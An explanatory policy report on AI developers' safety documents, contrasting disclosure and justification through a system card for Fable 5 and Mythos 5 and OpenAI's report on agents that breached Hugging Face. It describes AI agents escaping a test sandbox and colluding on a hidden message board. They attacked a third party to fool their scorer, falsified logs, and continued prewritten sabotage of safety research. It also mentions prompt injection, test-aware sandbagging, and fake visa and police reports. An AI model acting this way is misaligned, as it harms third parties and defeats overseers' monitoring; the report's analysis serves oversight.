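# Disclosure and justification in AI developers' safety documents

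## Facts and reasons in safety documents

Companies that build artificial intelligence (AI) models publish safety documents that describe what a model can do, how they tested it, which safeguards limit its use and, sometimes, what went wrong after people began using it. The most detailed documents come from a few companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, that train the most capable general-purpose models. Writers on AI policy usually call these companies "developers". There is no settled view of what their safety documents should contain.

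A disclosure requirement is a duty to report test results, methods, incidents and safeguards truthfully, without having to argue that the risk is acceptable. A justification requirement is a duty to explain, with evidence and assumptions, why a decision to train, use or release a model was acceptable. Either duty can come from a law or from a company's own policy. Reasons need evidence, so people who demand a justification normally want the facts as well. The disagreement is over whether developers also owe readers an explanation or can leave them to draw their own conclusions from the facts.

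*AI Companies Should Report Pre- and Post-Mitigation Safety Evaluations* (Bowen, Dombrowski and colleagues, 2025) makes a typical demand for facts. It calls on developers to publish test results from before and after they add safeguards, so that policymakers have the evidence they need to regulate. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (Buhl, Sett and colleagues, 2024) goes further and argues that a developer should be able to explain why it thinks a system is safe enough. It holds that a collection of relevant information does not provide this explanation, because someone still has to show that the information is sufficient.

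### The documents

A system card is a document that a developer publishes with a model to report its tests, risks and safeguards. The developer's staff write it, and its readers include customers, researchers and regulators. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026), for instance, covers the company's work before deployment to understand and reduce the risks of three related models. Developers also revise and extend their cards. OpenAI's *Deployment safety* page lists addenda for updated models next to the cards.

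The form grew out of the model card, which Margaret Mitchell and colleagues proposed in January 2019. *AI System Disclosures* (2024), by the US National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA), says a model card should contain basic information, intended and foreseeable uses, performance figures, descriptions of the training and test data, and ethical considerations and caveats. The list does not include the reasons for a release. In February 2022 Meta introduced system cards for whole products, arguing that several models often work together and a card for one of them gives only a partial picture. Developers adopted both forms voluntarily and filled them in unevenly. Meta broke down LLaMA's training data by source (67% came from CCNet, a collection of web text), but for LLaMA 2 it mentioned only a new mix of publicly available data. OpenAI declined to disclose GPT-4's size,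 hardware or training method. NTIA complained that such differences make it hard to tell whether a developer is concealing information or doesn't have it.

An incident report describes how a model or safeguard failed, the causes, and the remedies. Developers write these reports for the authorities, the people affected and the public, who do not always get the same details. In late September 2026 Anthropic detected that its model Claude had, among other things, filed fictitious visa applications with the US State Department and sent the Philadelphia police a false report of a killing. The company notified the authorities and published a report, but did not give details of every agency involved, according to the article *Incydent z AI. Model wysyłał fałszywe wnioski wizowe i zgłosił fikcyjne zabójstwo* by the Polish broadcaster RMF24.

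In a safety case, a developer argues step by step from evidence that a system is safe enough for a stated use in a stated setting. Engineers in nuclear power and aviation used safety cases long before AI developers became interested in them. Buhl and colleagues describe a process in which the developer writes the case before a major decision, an independent party reviews it, and it then goes to the decision-maker, such as a board of directors or a regulator. Definitions set slightly different standards. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) refers to a system that is "acceptably safe", which includes a judgement about how much risk to tolerate. *Safety Cases* (2024) uses the more factual-sounding standard that a system is unlikely to cause significant harm.

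A risk report is a periodic document that gathers the evidence for and against serious risk across a developer's models and practices. Under its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), Anthropic publishes one every three to six months, independently of any particular release. Internal experts draft it, the chief executive and a designated officer approve it, and the public gets a version with sensitive passages removed. Anthropic divides the contents into factual information and risk analyses, which include an explanation of whether and why the benefits justify the risks.

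Redwood Research's *Focus transparency on risk reports, not safety cases* uses the term "risk report" differently. Redwood, a non-profit that studies risks from advanced AI, wants a report that compiles the evidence, even if it makes no specific claim about the level of risk. A law that required "risk reports" could therefore impose either kind of duty, depending on which definition legislators had in mind.

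### What the reasons are for

The word "reasons" causes some of the confusion in this debate, because a developer can give reasons for the design of a test, a conclusion about risk, or a decision.

OpenAI explains much of its test design. In the GPT-5.6 card, it reports that it ran its tests for forbidden content without the surrounding safeguards to find out whether the model's own behaviour was good enough. It built those tests from difficult conversations, and it warns that the error rates do not represent average traffic. These explanations are not in dispute. Readers would misread the scores without them, so a duty to disclose methods already covers most of them.

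Assessing a developer's conclusion about risk requires its reasons as well as the facts. To forecast how GPT-5.6 Sol, the largest of the three models, would behave after release, OpenAI took past ChatGPT conversations with the previous model, had the new model write a new final reply to each, and ran an automatic check for disallowed content. The estimated rate of disallowed sexual content rose from 0.05% to 0.07%, or roughly 20 more replies in every 100,000. OpenAI judged the increase unlikely to be noise, but concluded that the absolute rate was low and that the model "meets our safety bar in this area". The two percentages are facts, or at least estimates with a published method. Whether 0.07% meets the bar depends on where OpenAI set it and why, and the passage includes no figure for the bar.

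Many conclusions of this sort concern a capability threshold, a level of dangerous ability that calls for stronger safeguards. Developers set their thresholds in a safety framework, a standing policy that matches capabilities to safeguards, such as Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy. OpenAI places the GPT-5.6 models below the highest level for cyberattacks, partly because in testing they could not carry out complete attacks on well-defended targets without help. A developer may also compare a model with one it has already assessed. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5 starts from an older assessment that Claude Fable 5 posed "very low alignment risk" (the risk that a model acts against its developer's intentions). Opus 5 was no more capable overall than Fable 5 and showed no new worrying traits. This argument is reasonable, but it offers no independent reassurance about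 Opus 5 to a reader who doubts the assessment of Fable 5.

Deciding to release a model, pause work on it, or resume that work is a further step that does not follow automatically from a conclusion about risk. As Buhl and colleagues point out, a developer that has shown its model to be under every threshold in its framework must still explain why systems under those thresholds are safe enough to deploy. A developer might also find the risk high and go ahead. Under Anthropic's policy, if the company judges that systems like its own impose a high absolute risk across the industry, it may still proceed partly on the ground that its own models add relatively little to the danger that other developers' models pose anyway. It must compare itself with its competitors and set out the benefits of continuing. If this argument plays a major role in the decision, the board and a separate oversight body,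 the Long-Term Benefit Trust, must approve the report.

The same issue arises when a developer pauses training. eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* (2026) reports that in August 2026 OpenAI halted its largest planned run of reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) while it strengthened its safeguards, after an unreleased model had reached external systems during internal tests. The facts of the incident explain why the company stopped, but not what would make it acceptable to start again.

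The dispute between disclosure and justification concerns conclusions and decisions.

### A worked example

In an invented case, a developer wants to know whether its new model can break into a well-defended computer network without human help. It builds a practice network and lets the model try 100 times. The model fails every time.

Under a disclosure requirement, the developer reports 0 successes in 100 runs, along with the test conditions: the model version, the tools it had, the time limit, the network's defences, and whether the usual safeguards were on. If the report is true and complete, the developer has met its duty. If it then releases the model and cites the test as its reason, it needs several premises beyond the test result to justify the release.

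It needs a claim about the success rate, to begin with, since 100 failures do not prove a rate of zero. Let *p* be the chance of success on a single run, and assume that the runs are independent. The chance of 100 failures in a row is then (1 − *p*)^100. The 95% upper bound is the value of *p* at which this chance has dropped to 5%:

*p* = 1 − 0.05^(1/100) ≈ 0.0295

If the true rate were above about 3%, a test of this length would produce a clean result less than one time in twenty. By this standard, any lower rate is compatible with the result.

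The developer must also believe that the test resembles real use, because the bound applies only to this practice network under these conditions. Real attackers can pick weaker targets and step in when the model gets stuck.

The testers may not have tried the model at full strength. Better instructions, better tools or more computing time might have turned some failures into successes, and further training after release might do the same. In their sketch of a safety case, Buhl and colleagues allow for a year's expected improvement from better prompting and supporting software, and require a new safety case once that margin is used up. A model might also recognise a test and hold back, in which case the 100 failures would be poor evidence of what it can do.

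Finally, the developer must regard the residual risk, the risk that remains after safeguards, as acceptable. Suppose that users make 10,000 real attempts. At the upper bound, the expected number of successes is 10,000 × 0.0295, or about 295. The true number may be zero, but the test cannot rule out 295. To lower the bound to one expected success in 10,000 attempts, the developer would need about 30,000 runs with no successes. Somebody would still have to decide whether one success is tolerable, which depends on the damage a break-in does, the chance that another safeguard stops it, and the model's benefits elsewhere. In their sketch, Buhl and colleagues set the limit at a yearly probability of one in ten million of an event that kills 1,000 people or more, though they offer the figure only as an illustration. A developer that used it would have to defend that choice and would need further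 premises to connect it with a count of failed break-ins.

Readers can work out or assess some of these premises without a justification requirement. Anyone can calculate the 3% bound from the disclosed result. A full account of the tools, prompts and safeguards would let an expert judge realism and full strength, perhaps better than the developer could. So the more thorough the disclosure, the less a duty to justify adds on those points. Acceptability is different, because a reader cannot infer from any amount of test detail how much risk the company was prepared to take, or for what benefit.

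Developers run into this problem in practice. Six days after publishing the *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), OpenAI expanded its discussion of the limits of its alignment tests, writing that "the absence of observed failures does not establish reliability across settings". It told readers to weigh the clean results against the failures that remained, the evidence that the model could recognise tests, and the limits of its monitoring. These facts help a reader to discount the clean results, but they don't amount to a reason for releasing the model.

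### Four questions

Documents, proposals and laws that otherwise have little in common can be compared by asking which facts the developer gives, which reasons it gives, who can check them, and what happens if they are inadequate.

The question about facts also covers omissions. In the invented case, a developer that ran its 100 tests only with safeguards switched on could report a true result that told readers little about what would happen if someone got round them. This is why it matters that Bowen and colleagues demand results with and without safeguards. A useful question about reasons is whether the developer states them or leaves readers to guess them from a heading such as "below the threshold".

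Outsiders have difficulty checking the facts in safety documents. Tang (2026) points out in *Safety Cases We Can Check Together* that they cannot confirm that the system an auditor examined is the one they are using, or that the record of the tests is complete. The Norwegian research institute Simula reports in *CAISS analysis of Anthropics system card for Fable 5 and Mythos 5* that outsiders could not reproduce several of the strongest benchmark results in one of Anthropic's cards, some of which depended on internal testing software or very large computing budgets. An argument is easier to check in one respect, because a reader can spot a missing step without access to the model, but the evidence for each step is as hard to verify as any other fact. External reviewers can check more than other outsiders if they see the material that the public version leaves out.

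The consequences of an inadequate document depend largely on who judges it. Anthropic recommends that third parties eventually decide which developers must argue for the safety of their systems and whether the arguments are good enough. Under its present policy, the chief executive and the responsible officer have the final say on the company's own risk assessment. The Business Times reported in *Anthropic pitches AI safety bill to lawmakers* that Anthropic has also shown US lawmakers a draft bill that would require developers to test their models and publish the findings, and would let the government block some releases. The government could act if a model posed an imminent risk of killing or injuring more than 50 people, or causing more than $1 billion in damage, through a biological weapon, a cyberattack or an escape from human control. The consequences are less clear for incident reports.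 After the false visa applications, the White House's Super Intelligence Force declared that developers must report security breaches at once, but RMF24 noted that its statement did not specify a penalty for reporting late.

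## A system card: Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5

On 9 June 2026 Anthropic released one language model in two versions, with a single system card of more than 300 pages. Claude Mythos 5 is available to a small number of vetted partners, without some of the usual safeguards. Claude Fable 5 is available to the public, with extra classifiers, programs that detect requests about cyberattacks, biology and a few other subjects and either block them or pass them to an older model, Claude Opus 4.8.

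The card is mostly test results. A typical passage describes a test, gives the scores of the new model and its predecessors, and adds a sentence or two of interpretation. Anthropic ran most of the tests itself, but the card also includes findings from outside groups, including METR, a research organisation that measures what AI systems can do, and the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body.

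The card opens with a list of corrections. In one, made on 25 June, Anthropic changed the executive summary's rating of alignment risk from "low" to "very low" to match a later section, not because of new evidence. Anthropic attaches no probability to either term, so a reader cannot tell how much the change matters.

### From test results to verdicts

The card concludes that Mythos 5 cannot yet automate AI research. For earlier models, Anthropic supported this conclusion with a set of research tasks that the models failed. Mythos 5 beat the thresholds for top human performance on all but one of these tasks, and Anthropic acknowledges that they no longer support the conclusion.

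Anthropic relies instead on its staff's experience. From 886 everyday uses of a nearly final version of the model, it collected mistakes that a competent researcher would not make. In 41 cases the model stated an unverified guess as fact, and in 16 it reported work as done or verified when it wasn't. Anthropic also looks for a sudden acceleration in progress. On the company's index of overall capability, Mythos 5 scored 161.3 and its predecessor, Mythos Preview, scored 158.9. Both scores are above the older trend by a similar amount, which Anthropic takes as a sign that progress is not speeding up further. However, the margins of error overlap widely, so a modest acceleration could go unnoticed. Anthropic's last piece of evidence is a set of internal measures of how much AI speeds up the company's research. It has published some of these elsewhere and withholds the rest for competitive reasons.

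METR tested the model on 38 of its hardest software tasks and could not establish an upper limit to the model's abilities. METR still thought the model probably could not "fully and reliably automate" research projects lasting several weeks, but said a more confident assessment would need more time, more tests and more information from Anthropic. The executive summary accurately reports that METR's testing "was consistent with" Anthropic's conclusion, but does not indicate how tentative METR was.

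Anthropic concludes from mixed evidence that breaking the cybersecurity safeguards is "extremely difficult (though not impossible)". It offered rewards to anyone who could get round a similar set of safeguards on Opus 4.8, and about 100,000 public attempts produced two successes on single tasks and no general method. AISI tested the safeguards on Fable 5 itself. Within a few hours it found a method that got answers to single questions about attacks, and after about two more days it could sometimes get several steps of a malicious task. It had not obtained a complete long task when the model was released, but it was still testing. A reader who gave more weight to AISI's results might choose a milder phrase than "extremely difficult".

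### The threshold for novel weapons

The card's most serious judgement concerns chemical and biological weapons, for which Anthropic has two capability thresholds. A model reaches the lower one, CB-1, if it can significantly help people who have basic technical training to make or obtain known types of weapon and use them. It reaches the upper one, CB-2, if it can replace the scarce expertise that is now the main barrier to developing new types. A well-resourced team with such a model would no longer need to recruit one of the few world-leading specialists.

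Anthropic treats Mythos 5 as having reached CB-1, although the evidence is mixed. The model scored 0.56 on virology questions, compared with an expert average of 0.22, but it did not reach even the lower of two levels of concern on a test of whether it could design DNA that evades suppliers' screening. Anthropic says explicitly that, given the model's general strength, it would need compelling evidence to place the model below CB-1.

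According to the executive summary, Mythos 5 without safeguards "can significantly uplift well-resourced threat actors" but does not cross the CB-2 threshold. These statements are compatible because the threshold concerns replacing experts, not making them faster. Anthropic explains that it thinks the model can probably accelerate expert teams and materially improve their chances, but that it cannot substitute for most forms of world-class expertise.

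Anthropic then lists the evidence for and against CB-2. The strongest evidence in favour came from an exercise in protecting rice against an engineered disease. Six biologists with doctorates each worked with an expert in language models, and each pair had 16 hours to design a strategy using Mythos 5. Three of the teams included specialists in plant disease, and the other three had general microbiologists. Two of the generalist teams outperformed all the specialist teams on both scientific quality and feasibility. Independent graders estimated that the plans would have taken 40 to 95 working days without AI. The sample was small, though, and the time saved is an estimate because the card describes no teams that worked without the model.

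However, reviewers found that the model recombined published knowledge but rarely proposed anything they considered new. It also carried out plans despite having detected flaws in them. Anthropic adds that AI systems tend to do worse in real use than on well-specified tests, and that getting the best scientific work out of them takes considerable skill. Anthropic also could not test the model's biological designs in a laboratory. It presents this as compounding the model's weaknesses, which is doubtful, because an untested design might work. The lack of testing makes the verdict less certain in both directions.

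Anthropic does not explain in the card how these considerations lead to "not crossed". It concedes that the model may now be able to replace a world-class expert "in a few areas". If one of those areas is the main barrier to a new weapon, the model could meet the definition of CB-2 while failing in most others. Anthropic may have good security reasons for not identifying the areas, but the verdict depends on whether one of them is that barrier, and readers cannot check this. Anthropic also states a burden of proof for CB-1 but not for CB-2, even though it places the model "near the border", where a default rule could decide the verdict.

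Anthropic makes a further argument to get from the threshold to the decision to release. It restricts the use of Fable 5 for advanced biological research and plans to give vetted users access to the biological abilities of Mythos 5. It admits that a determined and highly capable state would have "a significant chance" of gaining access to the unprotected model, for instance by stealing it. But it does not believe such states are prioritizing this, and it says the risk of such access is no higher than for other models on the market. This comparison covers only the likelihood of access, and the same state could do more damage with a more capable model.

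Anthropic concludes that the catastrophic risk from new weapons is "low, but higher than for any previous model, and with significant uncertainty". In this passage, it does not quantify "low" or weigh the benefits of release against the risk. It leaves a fuller discussion of the residual risk to a later report, so it released the model before giving its detailed reasons.

Even so, the reasons in the card are useful. If Anthropic had published only the scores and a list of safeguards, readers would have learned about the rice exercise but not that the verdict rests on a distinction between speeding up experts and replacing them. Because Anthropic published its reasoning, biologists outside the company can question that distinction or ask which areas Anthropic has in mind.

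### The criticism from CAISS

Researchers at Simula's Centre for AI Security and Safety (CAISS) compared the card with four earlier Anthropic cards and with cards from OpenAI and Google, without testing the models. They found that the new model had become worse at resisting prompt injection and at handling conversations about self-harm, and more likely to sabotage safety research. Their main criticism is that Anthropic gives these regressions little prominence beneath a reassuring headline. This criticism is fairer for some regressions than for others.

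According to Simula's summary, Mythos 5 is about seven times more likely than older versions to compromise safety research, a figure that comes from AISI. The card gives the rates as 14% for Mythos 5, 2% for Mythos Preview, and 1% each for Opus 4.7 and Opus 4.8, so the factor is seven against Mythos Preview and fourteen against the other two. To measure these rates, AISI wrote an opening for each session in which the model was already sabotaging the research, then recorded how often the model actively continued. In tests without such an opening, Mythos 5 did not sabotage anything. Simula's summary omits the prewritten openings, so a reader could easily take the figure to describe sabotage that the model starts by itself.

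Anthropic says in the card that it does not consider the behaviour "actively dangerous", because the sessions began with actions that the model had not chosen, and that it has seen similar results with earlier models. One of its own tests partly supports this. Mythos 5 was about as susceptible to such openings as the earlier Sonnet 4.6, though more so than Mythos Preview and Opus 4.8. AISI is uncertain about the implications but calls the increase "noteworthy". A model might drift into misconduct during real use, for instance through small, escalating steps, and a tendency to continue would then make the misconduct worse.

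The card includes both interpretations but gives them unequal prominence. The executive summary omits the result. A later list of key findings describes the model as "somewhat more vulnerable" to such openings and adds Anthropic's reassurance. The rise from 2% to 14% appears only in AISI's own text, about 30 pages later. CAISS's criticism is fair on this point, although the multiple it gives is accurate only with the condition it leaves out.

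The charge is weaker for self-harm, because the executive summary mentions "some regressions". In longer conversations, Mythos 5 responded appropriately 54% of the time, compared with 70% for Mythos Preview. The margins of error are 14 and 13 percentage points, so the scores alone do not show a decline, but Anthropic's policy experts also judged the new model slightly weaker. The summary says that new standing instructions in Anthropic's own app largely solved these problems and some others. Fable 5 scored 96% in the app but 58% without the instructions, so people who use the model through another company's product depend on that company to add similar protection, which Anthropic encourages. Anthropic also reports that the instructions did less to stop the model from endorsing self-harm as a way of coping.

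CAISS's criticism is best supported for prompt injection, an attack that hides instructions in material such as a web page or an email. An AI agent that reads the material may obey them as if they came from its user. Anthropic introduces its results by calling the Mythos models its "most resilient" to date and Fable 5 its "most robust generally-available model". The results give a less consistent picture:

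| Attacks that succeeded | Mythos Preview | Opus 4.8 | Mythos 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gray Swan benchmark, within 100 attempts | 6.1% | 9.6% | 4.8% |
| Coding, no added safeguards | 0.0% | 7.03% | 0.45% |
| Computer use, no added safeguards | 0.43% | 7.14% | 0.82% |
| Web browser, no added safeguards | 5.9% | 31.5% | 29.7% |
| Web browser, safeguards then in use | 2.0% | 0.5% | 6.5% |
| Web browser, updated safeguards | 0% | 0.08% | 0% |

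All of these figures are for models with extended reasoning switched on. Mythos 5 was much harder to attack than Opus 4.8 in coding and computer use, so CAISS's finding of a regression depends partly on the comparison. But in the browser, with the safeguards then in use, attacks on Mythos 5 succeeded 13 times as often as attacks on Opus 4.8, which was also generally available. Anthropic acknowledges this gap below its table and planned to introduce the updated safeguards. The executive summary, however, cites the Gray Swan, coding and computer-use results but omits the browser results.

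CAISS also objects to a hidden safeguard that reduced the model's performance on advanced tasks without telling users. According to a reader who quoted the first version of the card online on the day of its release, Anthropic wrote that its limits on requests about developing frontier AI models "will not be visible to the user". By 11 June Anthropic had switched to passing such requests to an Opus model, and its apps now notify the user. The objection was correct for the original version but no longer applies. The original card did disclose the policy, but an outside researcher who tested the model on those tasks could have recorded a low score without knowing that a safeguard had caused it.

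Simula says that Anthropic has stopped disclosing certain details about contamination, which occurs when test material gets into the training data. But it still finds Anthropic more informative on this subject than OpenAI and Google, and it notes comparable safety regressions in the documents for OpenAI's GPT-5.5.

### The choices behind the facts

A system card that stated only facts would still involve judgement. In the Fable and Mythos card, the statements that CAISS found too reassuring are based on real results, but much of their effect comes from which results Anthropic chose, which models it compared, and what it put first.

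The Gray Swan benchmark shows why the choice of test matters. Claude models have scored at or near its best possible score for several releases, and Anthropic says it needs harder tests. A record score is therefore weak evidence of how the model would handle new attacks, yet it is the result the executive summary highlights.

The choice of baseline has a similar effect. In its launch post, Anthropic described the level of misaligned behaviour in Mythos 5 as low and "similar to that of Opus 4.8". The card adds that the model does slightly worse than Mythos Preview. Opus 4.8 is a sensible baseline for the public, who could use it but not Mythos Preview. Mythos Preview is the better baseline for judging whether Anthropic's most capable models are becoming safer.

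In an unusual check on its own presentation, Anthropic gave Mythos Preview access to many of its internal discussions and asked it to review a near-final draft of the section on the new model's alignment. The review described the draft as fair and accurate, but noted that Anthropic had expected some of the regressions as a likely side effect of decisions to improve the model in other ways. The draft did not explain those decisions. Anthropic called the review broadly reasonable, though warmer in tone than Mythos Preview's own list of concerns seemed to merit. Such a review can reveal omissions, but it is not independent, because Anthropic built the reviewer and controlled what it could read.

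Staufer, Reuel and colleagues (2025), in *Audit Cards*, propose a more systematic way to expose choices of this kind. An audit card can be a separate document or a part of a system card. It sets out the following about an evaluation:

- who carried it out, with their expertise and background
- what they tested, and for what purpose
- how they tested it and how to interpret the scores
- what access, time, money and computing power they had
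- how the developer or client chose them, and who paid
- who reviewed the work, and how readers can ask for corrections.

Throughout, the evaluators should also state their assumptions and the limitations of their findings, and justify their methods, though this would not be a justification for releasing the model.

Staufer and colleagues scored 20 evaluation reports from 2023 to 2025 on these nine points, with 0 for no information, 1 for minimal and 2 for comprehensive. The average score was 0.86. Reports scored highest on limitations (1.30) and on what the evaluators tested (1.25), and much lower on access and resources (0.35) and on selection and payment (0.15). Readers of a typical report could learn what an evaluator found but had little basis for judging how thorough its testing could have been or how independent it was.

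METR's contribution to the Fable and Mythos card states that METR had access through the ordinary programming interface, received only a little extra information from Anthropic, and would have needed more time to form a confident view. These details belong in an audit card, and they help readers see how little they can conclude from the word "consistent" in the executive summary. The passage does not mention whether Anthropic paid for the work.

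Audit cards would not have solved the problem with the browser results. Staufer and colleagues scored how thoroughly a report covers each point, and Anthropic had already published the attack rates, the number of attempts and the comparisons. A complete audit card can still accompany an executive summary that picks the most favourable number. To limit that choice, someone outside the company would have to set the tests and baselines in advance, or require the summary to list every regression above a certain size. Writing those rules would also take judgement, but it would be the judgement of people who aren't selling the model.

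### The incentive to mislead

If developers' choices of emphasis follow their interests, system cards may become less reliable as the stakes rise. An honest card for a more dangerous model is more alarming. Governments that are already worried may respond by restricting the developer, which has more to lose from a delay if its rivals are close. The developer therefore has a stronger motive to make the risk look low to governments, the public and even its own staff. Outsiders may also find it harder to detect such understatement, because they will have less time between releases and more of the evidence will be secret. Staufer and colleagues point out more generally that companies under evaluation, in AI and other industries, have strong incentives to influence how the results appear.

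Other factors work in the opposite direction. People examine a document more closely when it is more important, and developers may put more work into it. AI systems can also help repeat experiments and read more records than any human team could.

The Fable and Mythos card fits the pessimistic argument only in part. Anthropic withheld measures for competitive reasons and led with its best results on prompt injection. But it also put its finding on biological weapons in the executive summary, called the judgement "much less clear" than for previous models, and later in the card volunteered that a state might steal the model. If the motive to mislead grew with the danger, that finding should have been the hardest to find. The most one-sided presentation concerned browser attacks, a problem Anthropic expected to fix soon. Concern for how the product looked at launch would explain this at least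 as well as fear of government action.

There is also little evidence of a trend. Google's four reports in Staufer and colleagues' sample scored 1.00, 0.67, 0.56 and 1.44 in order of publication, which is not a steady decline. But the scores measure completeness, not honesty, and the sample ends early in 2025, before models as capable as Mythos 5 were released. The argument gives outsiders a good reason to check system cards closely, but it does not show that developers are already misleading them more than before.

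A developer that publishes a detailed card gives critics more to work with than one that publishes almost nothing. CAISS could criticise Anthropic over the sabotage figure because Anthropic had published it. In Staufer and colleagues' sample, the reports from Mistral in October 2023 and for DeepSeek's R1 in January 2025 shared the lowest average, 0.22. Each gave minimal information about what its developer had tested and how, and none on the other seven points. If critics treat a flawed card more harshly than a missing one, developers will have a reason to disclose less.

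## Incident reports: OpenAI's models and the Hugging Face breach

An incident report, unlike a system card, starts from an event the developer did not plan. It can explain what happened, why it happened, and why it is acceptable to resume the work. A developer can cover one of these thoroughly and say almost nothing about another.

In July 2026 OpenAI was measuring how well its models could attack computer systems. It ran them as agents, programs that carry out long tasks on their own, in a test environment that was supposed to keep them off the internet. The agents got out, and between 11 and 13 July they broke into parts of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. On 26 August OpenAI published a technical report on the breach, and METR published *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), written jointly with Redwood Research.

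### What the investigators could see

OpenAI could draw on its own logs, staff and training records. It reviewed millions of past model runs and brought in outside advisers, including the security firm CrowdStrike, to validate its main findings. Its account covers events from the spring, when agents first used an internal service in unintended ways, through the company's response in late July.

Three people from METR and Redwood spent six days at OpenAI over three visits. OpenAI gave them more than 70,000 messages and files the agents had exchanged, and about 1,300 transcripts that included the agents' written reasoning. They also questioned nine OpenAI researchers. They could not run the main model or search OpenAI's systems themselves, but OpenAI supplied more data on request. Their agreement covered seven questions about the agents' behaviour between 26 June and 13 July. It excluded how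 well the safeguards worked, the extent of the security damage and OpenAI's plans for preventing a repeat.

OpenAI also had the right to remove any non-public information from the report, apart from the general scope and terms of the work. According to a statement at the top, OpenAI removed nothing important to the conclusions except where the text notes it. METR took no payment, but it used about $400,000 worth of free access to OpenAI's models. It admits that its wish not to discourage developers from inviting investigators in future influenced some drafting and editing decisions, but it stands by its conclusions.

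The transcripts were too long for three people to read, so they left most of the analysis to GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models involved in the attack. It made mistakes that they did not notice for some time, and it tended to adopt the point of view of the agents it was reviewing. They did not catch it lying, but they are not confident that they would have noticed if it had.

### What happened

The best-known figures come from METR and Redwood, which found that about 1,200 agents had used an unauthorised message board and that about 700 of these went on to take part in the attack. An internal research model, which OpenAI did not intend to release, accounted for about 95% of the agents involved, and GPT-5.6 Sol for about 5%. Of the 533 agents that had been on the board for at least four hours when the attack started, more than 90% quickly joined in.

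OpenAI covers the damage, which was outside the other investigators' remit. The agents reached Hugging Face's production systems, obtained a limited amount of internal data and downloaded four private code repositories. OpenAI also gives a history of warnings that it missed or underestimated:

- In late May an internal team saw agents using a message board and gaining forbidden access to the internet.
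- On 27 June a security alert led staff to one of the cybersecurity tests. The on-call team advised that they did not need to stop it.
- On 5 July staff discovered that agents had taken control of an internal service. They shut it down and made repairs.
- On 7 July the tests resumed, and the next day agents were back on the internet.
- On 19 July another alert prompted the investigation that connected OpenAI's agents to Hugging Face a day later.

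Hugging Face had already announced the breach on 16 July. OpenAI contacted it the next day, as a customer, to ask whether any of OpenAI's data was affected. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) describes the earlier episodes as signs that OpenAI "missed and failed to act on". OpenAI says more mildly that, with hindsight, some signals "could have triggered an earlier response". OpenAI supplied the dates, which readers can use to choose between the two descriptions.

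Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*, points out that OpenAI left out the exact instructions it gave the agents. METR and Redwood partly fill this gap. They report that the instructions clearly told each agent to use only one specified weakness in its target and said that it would fail if it used another route. This rules out the simplest excuse for the agents, that nobody had told them the limits.

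The reports appear to conflict over whether the agents falsified records of their actions. OpenAI says that none of the attempts it observed affected the logs that its graders and monitors ultimately receive. METR and Redwood found false entries in at least 96 of the transcripts that OpenAI gave them, or about 7%. All of these were small tests by the agents and easy to spot. Both statements could be true if OpenAI's monitors use a different record. However, METR and Redwood assumed that they had the real transcripts, and they did not see OpenAI's report before publication, so they could not respond to its claim. This matters because closer monitoring of what agents think and do is a large part of OpenAI's remedy.

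### Why it happened

OpenAI blames a rare combination of impossible tasks, persistent models and messages from other agents. Its evidence on the tasks is strong. The test had 898 tasks. No model had ever solved 198 of them (22%), but those 198 made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board. Agents were also more likely to join the board the longer they were allowed to work.

OpenAI traces part of the problem to training, which sometimes rewarded models for results they got by forbidden means, such as copying a reference answer they were not supposed to reach. In one of the training runs behind the main model, unauthorised probing of the surrounding computer systems became more common as training went on. Agents also sent far more messages sharing things they shouldn't have.

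METR and Redwood agree with OpenAI that impossible tasks led to the attack, but give a different motive for it. OpenAI says that the agents were trying to find or steal solutions. In METR and Redwood's account, the agents had worked out how to produce the answers within hours of finding each other, days before the attack. They believed that an automatic scorer would also check how they had obtained the answers, and they attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the scorer worked so that they could fool it. OpenAI was not running such a check.

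METR and Redwood's account of the main motive is better supported than OpenAI's. They compared the reasons agents gave in their own reasoning, and curiosity about the scorer was the most common. The difference is partly one of emphasis, since some agents were looking for solutions and OpenAI does report attempts to deceive the grader, but it still affects the remedy. A developer that fears theft of answers can put them out of reach, but if agents will attack a third party because they misunderstand how they are being marked, the developer also has to consider what they believe about the test.

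METR and Redwood cite an estimate by the test's designers that 30–40% of the targets cannot be broken in the intended way. Those tasks should have remained unsolved, yet only 22% of all tasks did. One possible explanation is that OpenAI did not check how agents broke the targets, and gave them credit for some of these tasks when they used an unintended method.

OpenAI calls the breach an "outlier scenario". That fairly describes its scale, but is less convincing for the underlying behaviour, which OpenAI found growing during training. METR and Redwood could not settle the question because their agreement did not let them examine whether the incident was part of a wider pattern or how the behaviour arose in training, so readers depend on OpenAI for that part of the explanation. A month earlier, according to The Decoder, METR had proposed that developers log all such incidents and investigate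 the most serious ones in depth, ideally with independent researchers, to find out how training and deployment had produced the models' motives.

### Why it was acceptable to resume

OpenAI restarted its cybersecurity tests on 7 July, two days after finding that agents had taken over an internal service. In its account of the restart, OpenAI lists the repairs but does not explain why it considered them sufficient. It also says that the leaders responsible for handling incidents did not understand the message board's significance at the time.

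The obvious argument for restarting would have been that the agents could no longer use the route they had found. This assumes that they would not find another, but they did within a day. If OpenAI had required someone to write the argument down, a reviewer might have questioned this assumption or asked what the agents had been telling each other. We cannot know whether anyone would have done so, but a list of repairs is less likely to prompt these questions.

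After the breach, OpenAI shut down the main model and decided to restore other models case by case, subject to monitoring, review and limits on their network access. It does not say how well a safeguard must work to meet these conditions. (A later section covers the more detailed rules it subsequently drew up for training runs.) OpenAI argues that its new monitoring would have alerted the security team more than a day before the agents entered Hugging Face's systems. It also reports that models are far less likely to attack outside systems when they run with the safeguards of its public products. This is reassuring for customers but less relevant to tests in which OpenAI deliberately switches off some of those safeguards.

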